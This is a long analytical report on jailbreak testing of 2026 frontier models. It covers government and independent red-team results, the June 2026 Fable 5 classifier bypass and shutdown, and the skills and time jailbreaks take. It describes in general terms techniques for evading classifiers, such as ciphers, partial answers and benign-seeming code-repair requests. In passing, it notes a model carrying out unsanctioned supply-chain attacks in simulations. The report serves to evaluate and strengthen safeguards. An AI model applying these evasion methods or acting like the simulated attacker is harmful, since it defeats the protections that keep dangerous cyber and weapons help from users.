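The original rules for GPT-5.5 promised $25,000 for the *first* universal jailbreak. In July, with less than three weeks of testing left, OpenAI also doubled the reward for that model, which may be weak evidence that nobody had yet claimed it. But the permanent programme may pay for more than one jailbreak, and OpenAI could also have raised the reward because too few skilled people had applied.

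A published result for GPT-5.6 would be especially useful because its design has come closer to Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models in the family have new classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. Because the safeguards keep changing, a statement that someone had or hadn't won would mean little without the date and the amount of testing.

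## Results from government institutes and independent testers

Participants in OpenAI's bounties must keep their findings secret, but OpenAI has published summaries of what government institutes found when they attacked some of the same models. Independent laboratories need less cooperation from developers because they can buy access to finished products. They can also run the same attacks on competing models, which no developer's bounty does.

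### Government tests of OpenAI's models

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* after two years of testing. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards are improving, but every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied between companies. Davies reports the same about his team's attempts to find universal jailbreaks.

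Companies take part in this testing voluntarily. OpenAI says it was one of the first to sign agreements with both AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. The 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 under those agreements found configuration faults and ordinary security flaws as well as weaknesses in the classifiers. AISI's published jailbreak results for the later models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 concern cyberattacks.

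AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how effective the final setup was.

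The results for GPT-5.6 were no better. OpenAI published them in the model's system card on 9 July 2026, and press reports picked them up in August. AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with AISI reporting jailbreaks and OpenAI improving the system in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some got the model to complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to reduce its performance on public benchmarks of offensive hacking.

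AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the monitor that makes the final decision, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and could immediately check how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An ordinary attacker learns only that a request was blocked. "Within hours" is therefore probably too short an estimate for an outsider with the same skills, though nobody has published a figure for how much the extra information helped.

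By OpenAI's reasoning, universal jailbreaks matter most, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would make slow progress. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 80.6% of high-risk cyber content, compared with 94.8% in biology. If the misses were random, an attack with ten dangerous steps would escape notice about once in 13 million attempts, but a universal jailbreak removes that protection.

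OpenAI reports no AISI results on biology for GPT-5.6, so the cyber findings can't be extended to questions about biological weapons. OpenAI also doesn't say how much of AISI's search was manual. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so its testers had powerful automated tools available. The GPT-5.6 results are strong evidence that the safeguards can fail, but weaker evidence of what a person could achieve by hand.

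As of late November 2026, AISI's list of red-team posts didn't include one on these jailbreaks. The published details come from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed

By the time GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. OpenAI doesn't describe the individual fixes. AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

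OpenAI added new activation classifiers to Sol and Terra, the two larger models. When the classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to resume or block it. Sol's cyber safeguards also block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because this interrupts more legitimate work, people using ChatGPT or Codex can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

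OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under this jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further changes it succeeded on none. But AISI's success in round after round shows that repairing the safeguards against one attack guarantees little about the next.

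Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They combined manual and automated methods and, like AISI, could read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch, but it doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks the testers found or how long these took, so the results can't be compared with AISI's.

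OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it updated GPT-5.6 in August, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. It made larger changes in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold reduction. OpenAI also gave its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk, which should help with requests that look harmless individually.

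OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra resists jailbreaks better over long tasks and that the company retested it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Those retests can confirm that old attacks no longer work, but AISI had succeeded by finding new ones. Another search for new attacks would be a better test of Astra. AISI published a result on Astra in September, but it concerns unsanctioned supply-chain attacks that the model carried out in simulations rather than jailbreaks by users.

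### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the variation between named companies by running the same 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It took most of its techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few itself.

In the expert-guided part of the test, a single red-teamer chose combinations of known techniques based on experience of what tends to succeed, but had to divide them evenly among 23 basic ways of presenting a harmful request. Software then ran them all, and nobody adjusted an attack after seeing a model's response. The results therefore measure how well a skilled person can choose techniques in advance, without the trial and error that manual red teaming normally depends on.

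Running every attack on all 360 test requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages. In the first, each attack faced eight requests in each of five domains and had to succeed on at least four to advance in that domain. This stage alone took 60,000 attempts per model. In the second, the remaining attacks faced 24 new requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half. Those that passed then faced all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal jailbreaks if they succeeded on at least 75%. The screening probably eliminated few good attacks, since one that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

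In each domain, half the requests state a harmful aim openly, and the other half ask for inherently dangerous technical information without stating a purpose. To succeed on 54 of 72 requests, an attack has to work on at least 18 of each kind, so a method that only makes harmful aims sound innocent isn't enough.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
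|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert reused a few effective techniques across Grok's 448 jailbreaks, so they represent fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, and one good repair might stop dozens of attacks at once. Timm and colleagues allow for this overlap in estimating the cost of finding a jailbreak. But overlap can't explain a difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

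Basic refusal training doesn't seem to explain the difference between the models either. When the researchers made the test requests without any jailbreak, every model refused almost all of those about chemistry and explosives, so a test using only plain questions would have made the four models look about equally safe in those two domains. The difference appeared when someone disguised the request or pressured the model.

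The testing conditions differed slightly. In the first stage, Fable 5 and Sol, the two strongest models, ran at a medium reasoning level, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest. This was the main difference, and it should have made Fable 5 and Sol easier to break.

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They attribute the strength of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The dates fit that explanation, but the researchers tested finished products from the outside, so they couldn't measure how much of the protection came from the classifiers and how much from better safety training.

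### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet this standard.

FAR.AI deliberately kept the standard modest by basing it on defenses that several developers already use in their products, so a company can hardly argue that meeting it is impossible. But because the best-defended models largely determined the standard, the fact that they meet it doesn't show that it is high enough.

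Even among the listed techniques, finding no working attacks in a random sample doesn't establish that none exist. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true share of working attacks is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could still work, though the real number could well be zero.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer examination. The test is better suited to the second purpose, because a model that fails has an obvious problem, but one that passes still needs testing by people who can adapt their attacks.

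### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

AISI and FAR.AI reached opposite results on two generations of OpenAI's models:

| Model | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal cyber jailbreak after six hours | No universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | No universal jailbreaks (Sol) |

The main reason is probably that FAR.AI excluded adaptive methods, which learn from the target's responses. Timm and colleagues note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the strongest models, where adaptive methods can be particularly effective. They left those methods for later versions because a search against a live model is too expensive to repeat across thousands of combinations. Their examples of excluded methods include AISI's own technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

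AISI also had much better feedback than FAR.AI. FAR.AI used the same commercial interface as any paying developer, so it received the model's answers but not the monitor's reasoning.

The tasks also differed. FAR.AI scored written answers in an ordinary chat, whereas some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working while the model carried out long tasks as an agent. A long task gives safeguards more chances to detect an attack, but many of the individual steps may look like routine security work, a weakness that a chat test could miss.

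Timing may have made a small difference. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on blocking the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch, so even exact copies of AISI's attacks might have failed. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after each set of improvements.

Together, the two results suggest that someone who combines public techniques without adapting them is unlikely to find a universal jailbreak for Sol, while specialists with inside information can find one in hours. A capable criminal would be somewhere between the two, able to learn from failed attempts but not to read the monitor's reasoning. Neither test shows how long such a person would need, or whether OpenAI would suspend the account first.

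The same caution applies to Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested only after Anthropic had responded to the June bypass. FAR.AI also tried to exclude from its test set ambiguous requests like those in that bypass.

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026 to collect outside evaluations in one place. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article gives no figures for this, so it doesn't show which classifiers hold up longest.

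The tracker gives figures for its prompt-injection tests, in which the attacker is a third party rather than the user. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best performer, 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Argon's score doesn't show that Google has fixed the weakness FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the attacker in that case was the user.

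### Single harmful answers

Fable 5 and Sol could have given some harmful answers and still received zeros from FAR.AI. An attack that succeeded on three of the eight requests in a domain would have dropped out in the first stage, and one that worked on 50 of 72 would have failed in the last. Timm and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 "rarely" produced successful attacks in early trials, which suggests that some worked. An automated study that counts individual harmful completions could therefore report failures in Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 without contradicting the leaderboard.

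Counting harmful answers and counting universal jailbreaks can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on each of two models, with ten requests per attack. On the first model, every attack gets one harmful answer, for a total of 100. On the second, one attack gets harmful answers to all ten requests and the other 99 get none, for a total of ten. The first model looks ten times worse by number of harmful answers, but only the second has a universal jailbreak, which has a good chance of working on an eleventh request.

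The more useful count depends on the harm. The second model is more worrying for a long weapons process, but the first may be more worrying where a single answer can do most of the damage, as in some hacking. On the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, according to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets 0 for scope if it works for only one specific action or target and can't be adapted. It gets the maximum of 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

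### Claims that nobody has confirmed

The only evidence for some well-publicised jailbreaks comes from the people who announced them. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced successes in June and July 2026, and the security company AIM Intelligence issued a press release about a jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI lists no post that replicates either claim. FAR.AI's results can't establish whether the claims are true, because they include no test of Opus 4.6. Even if they did, a fixed set of attacks would provide little evidence about a new technique.

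These claims may be true. Pliny and AIM Intelligence both specialise in this work, and AISI's record makes it likely that skilled people can break most deployed models in some way. But an announcement can leave out the details needed to tell a universal jailbreak from a lucky answer, such as how many requests the tester tried, how many succeeded, and whether a classifier covered the dangerous subject.

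Keeping a working prompt secret is sensible, and it doesn't have to stop others from confirming that the prompt works. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report but gave the affected companies the full version before publication. They also offer it on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers. Anyone with a genuine jailbreak could do the same and let a recipient report whether it works.

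## The Claude Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Anthropic has confirmed one bypass of Fable 5, which researchers at Amazon found within days of the model's release. Anthropic called the bypass minor, but the US government treated it as a threat to national security, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so only its safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

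In its launch post, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long agentic tasks either, though AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short initial test. The Washington think tank CNAS describes AISI's result in stronger terms in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It cites the documentation Anthropic published with the model and reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days. Anthropic also said at launch that some jailbreaks would probably always be possible.

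Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that same week. Despite the classifiers, they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic publicly described the request as looking like routine code repair.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding before it told the government. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted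 officials that evening and the next morning, but doesn't say what they told them.

Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

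At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the cut-off with a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute and received its last reply at 9:57 p.m.

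### Why the same request can serve defense or attack

A developer and a criminal might use the same words to ask a model to look for flaws in the same code. A classifier that reads only the text will give both requests the same score, so it has to block both or neither, and more training can't change that.

Classifiers for chemical weapons have an easier task because hardly anyone legitimately needs instructions for making a nerve agent, whereas many people repair code as part of their everyday work. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 requests to find flaws in code comes from an attacker. Blocking all such requests would block 9,999 legitimate ones for each malicious one, and the attacker might get the same help from another model.

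Anthropic notes that people sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or security patches, so even fixing a flaw can help an attacker. Anthropic still wants to allow much of this work, because security professionals have long held that knowing about flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by checking users instead of prompts, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Fable 5 had to serve anyone with an account, so Anthropic relied on a wide safety margin, and it considers the request in Amazon's report a borderline case within that margin.

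### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's "AI czar", gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. According to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and that the government issued the order "reluctantly".

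Anthropic said the finding didn't justify a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, the company called the finding a narrow, potential jailbreak and said the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. It argued that no developer could release a new model if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. that day and given Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

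The two accounts agree that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until the order arrived and argued on the calls that the bypass wasn't serious. They differ on how much chance the company had to act differently. Officials say they spent hours that Friday trying to persuade it, while Anthropic's source describes a sudden ultimatum. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic already knew about the technique from Amazon, but it may not have known how alarmed the government was. Anthropic's repair came more than two weeks later, so the company probably couldn't have produced a tested fix that day. It could have withdrawn the model while working on one, but chose not to.

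A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

### How serious the bypass was

As its main evidence, Anthropic reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If this is right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got from other models.

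Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter says that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings.

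The signatories partly disagree with Anthropic. They consider Mythos-class models good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", whereas Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Anthropic's description is closer to the government's and makes a bypass of the classifiers sound more worrying. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market weren't national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos.

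The government seems to have been judging what the underlying model could do once someone bypassed its safeguards, while Anthropic was judging what the model produced in the demonstration. The comparison with weaker models is relevant only to Anthropic's question. According to Anthropic, the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known. A test on easy material can't show whether the technique would have worked on difficult code, where Fable 5 might have found something that Haiku couldn't. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos fairly describes the report, but it doesn't establish what a more ambitious attacker could have done.

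Anthropic first mentioned the code demonstrating an exploit in its post of 30 June. Its statement of 12 June had described only the discovery of vulnerabilities. The company's July policy lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the classifiers missed something they were meant to catch, even if the result was harmless. Anthropic's label of "minor" therefore depends on how little the code added to what other models offer.

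The government has published almost nothing that would allow a comparison. The letter of 12 June did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that the bypass gave access to much more dangerous abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits for them. Anthropic, by contrast, described the flaws as known and minor. Outsiders can't check either account without the Amazon report, though Moussouris's reading favors Anthropic's.

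### Why the order is weak evidence of severity

The government's decision to shut down a product because of the jailbreak does not by itself show that the jailbreak was very dangerous, because officials had other worries about these models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The same report says that Anthropic had lost trust by giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

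Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the Amazon jailbreak or gained access to Mythos, though Nolan and Tom's Hardware summarise this report differently. It was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak. CyberScoop reported that a separate researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5 had also alarmed officials.

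Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some AI export controls, questioned whether national security was the real motive.

The Commerce Department gave its fullest explanation in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department. He also said the letter hadn't been reviewed by other agencies and didn't need to be. His answer suggests that the Amazon finding may have prompted the order without being its whole basis. He released no evaluation, so it's impossible to tell how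 much the bypass influenced the decision.

The legal basis for the order doesn't help establish how severe the jailbreak was either. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither depends on how many tasks a jailbreak unlocks or how much it adds to existing tools. The firm also says that treating remote use of a model as an export is unprecedented, since the department's published advice had suggested otherwise. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

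### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the shutdown, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. In the first concession, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed an approved list of organisations to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

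The version without cyber safeguards returned first, even though the complaint was that someone had bypassed the safeguards on the other version. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than a classifier. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

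Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), his letter cites Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases and disclose malicious use of either model. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

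### The new classifier

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure covers only the specific technique that Amazon reported, not variations designed to avoid the classifier. Anthropic also hasn't said how many attempts it tested or how much they differed from one another. Even a failure rate just under 1% can matter if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need about 69 attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once. In practice, Anthropic might notice so many blocked requests from one account, and the attempts might all fail for the same reason.

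As with Fable 5's other classifiers, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Someone who repeats the demonstration may well get much the same answer from the weaker model. The block is useful mainly for harder requests, where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 would miss. That fits Anthropic's stated aim of withholding only what other models can't do, but it also means that the repair made little difference to whether users could get the findings that led to the shutdown.

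Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier, meant to stop a technique the company considered harmless, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It doesn't say how much more often. Users had been complaining about interruptions since the launch. The experts wrote in their open letter that the guardrails became a joke among security workers on the first day because the model refused basic defensive tasks. Anthropic had reported that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, but that figure covered all users, and people who code all day would presumably trigger the cyber classifiers more often than most.

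### Who checked the repair

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, as Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Their judgement deserves some weight, since CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary, with no account of what CAISI tried or how often it succeeded. Anthropic also reviewed the original report with Amazon, but doesn't say whether Amazon's researchers tried to break the new safeguards.

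If CAISI did find the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, that is awkward for the government's case, because Amazon had bypassed those same safeguards. But both findings can be true, since a system can resist nearly everything testers try and still misjudge one kind of borderline request.

There is little evidence since July about whether the block held. FAR.AI's July tests don't help much because they were meant to exclude ambiguous requests like Amazon's. On 1 September, Anthropic replaced the model with Fable 5.1 and loosened the restrictions that users had complained about. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of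 the interruptions.

A reduction of that size could come from a classifier that is better at recognising harmless work, or from a higher threshold that also lets more attacks through. Only a new test of the Amazon technique on Fable 5.1 could show whether the original block survived the change, and Axios reports no such test. The government let the new model go on general sale, which is a weak sign that officials were satisfied. The absence of public complaints is an even weaker sign, because anyone who bypasses the classifier can now report it privately.

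### Reporting the next one

Anthropic set up several channels for reports and feedback when Fable 5 returned. Besides the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks, there is an email address for comments on what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. It also announced a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock. Anthropic can examine recent traffic to investigate a report, because since the launch it has kept data from Mythos-class models, including business customers' data, for 30 days.

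Anthropic also promised to notify the government when it finds a significant jailbreak and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It promised to give officials access to its most capable future models and their safeguards before release.

Amazon had already told Anthropic what it had found, so a faster way to report jailbreaks would probably not have prevented the shutdown. The larger problem was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how much the finding mattered. To address this, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. CNAS argued for a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk before the government chose a response. In June, Anthropic published its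 comparison with other models only after the shutdown. Under CNAS's proposal, the government would have made that comparison itself before deciding whether to act.

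## The skills, time and money a jailbreak takes

The effort a jailbreak takes depends on the defense and on how much the attacker wants from the model. Published figures range from ten minutes to 100 hours of work, and from $58 upwards in fees. Amazon's researchers found their bypass of Fable 5 within two days of its release, while 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty found no universal jailbreak in two months. The two tasks were too different for this to show that Amazon's researchers were more skilled.

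### Five kinds of expertise

Breaking a guarded model can take a sense of how models respond to wording, knowledge of how classifier systems are built, enough subject knowledge to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, programming skill, and persistence. Much of the evidence that these skills matter is indirect, because contests mostly record whether an attack worked.

Of the skills used in jailbreaking, a feel for wording has the strongest evidence that it helps. In tests by Timm and colleagues, an expert's combinations of techniques worked many times more often than random ones.

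It is harder to tell how much knowledge of classifiers helps. Anthropic reports that successful participants in the February 2025 demonstration used ciphers to get around the output classifier, which suggests that they understood the defence, but someone could also arrive at a cipher by trial and error. In the first bounty, Anthropic explained the system's architecture to every participant, so we can't tell from the results how people would have done without that explanation.

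Participants in the contests needed little subject knowledge because the grader supplied it. Someone who knew no chemistry could learn from the grader that an answer about chemical weapons wasn't detailed enough, and the practice rubrics in Anthropic's later bounties showed what a detailed answer contains.

Some subject knowledge probably still helped. One of the February 2025 winners got past the last question only by feeding the model parts of the answer. Someone who knows the related legitimate science can presumably also reword a dangerous question as an innocent one more easily.

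In FAR.AI's checks on its own grading, two labelers who weren't subject experts usually agreed when they judged the same answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, with 1 as the maximum). So people without the relevant training can recognise a specific answer fairly consistently, even if they can't tell whether it is correct.

Participants in the first bounty didn't need to program, because they could type their prompts into Anthropic's web console. Automated traffic seems to have accounted for little of the estimated time. Automation may matter more against stronger systems. The experts who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage cascade used automated tools, but that is one case, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the experts could have succeeded without them.

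### Who took part

Sharma and colleagues give the fullest account of a red-teaming group. The people they invited to the first bounty included academic researchers, university professors, experienced contractors who red-team language models, and motivated newcomers. Applicants described themselves as new to jailbreaking, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters. Most of those invited had tried jailbreaking before.

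Anthropic selected nearly all of the participants from written applications. It had Claude 3 Opus rate applicants' answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the highest scorers. These scores partly reflect how well people write about jailbreaking. The ethics criterion was sensible, but it would also tend to exclude the people the classifiers are meant to stop.

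Even this selected group sent in 28 reports, out of 113, that Anthropic couldn't use: 17 were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject and two were superseded by resubmissions. That left 85 for the analysis. Sharma and colleagues don't break the results down by experience, so the results don't show whether the full-time bug hunters did better than the newcomers.

Even less has been published about the people who succeeded. Anthropic named the February 2025 winners but did not describe their training, their jobs or how many hours each of them worked. Their success therefore can't be used as evidence that a jailbreak takes any particular background.

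### The February 2025 demonstration as a funnel

The demonstration was open to anyone, so its figures show how quickly a crowd thins out:

| Stage | People or teams | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tried the demonstration | 13,960 | – |
| Passed the first question | 339 | 2.4% |
| Passed the seventh question | 6 | 1.8% |
| Passed all eight questions | 4 | 67% |
| Did so with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal | 1 | 25% |

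The first drop is a poor measure of ability, because many of the 13,621 people who passed no questions were probably not trying seriously. They averaged roughly half an hour and fewer than 40 chats each, while the 339 who passed a question averaged about 11 hours and nearly 900 chats.

The same averages are the best available evidence that persistence helps, together with the fact that nobody passed all eight questions until the sixth day, but they don't prove that persistence caused the success. Passing a question gives people a reason to continue, so successful participants would spend more hours even if the extra time didn't help them. Anthropic also announced its prizes on the third day, when people already partway through had the most to gain from staying.

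Of the 339 people who passed the first question, only six passed the seventh. This drop is more likely to reflect skill, since all 339 had already beaten the system once. Most of those six also passed the eighth question. A method that works on seven questions may usually work on one more, but six cases are too few to tell.

### How long successful attacks took

In Anthropic's later bounties, participants had to estimate how long they had spent developing each attack they reported. Cunningham and colleagues give these figures:

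| System | What the time refers to | Finds | Self-reported hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Universal jailbreaks | 4 | 27 on average |
| Single exchange classifier | Universal jailbreak | 1 | 100 |
| Two-stage cascade | High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 33 on average |
| Production-grade system | High-risk vulnerability | 1 | 30 |

The first two rows describe attacks that got answers to all eight questions. The last two include attacks that got as few as six answers, which should be easier to find, so the drop from 100 hours to 33 doesn't mean that the cascade was weaker than the exchange classifier.

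The 100 hours are less impressive given that the exchange classifier's other high-risk vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues say that the production-grade system's 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. The average of the exchange classifier's two times is therefore between 50 and 65 hours, and a third find could have changed it a lot.

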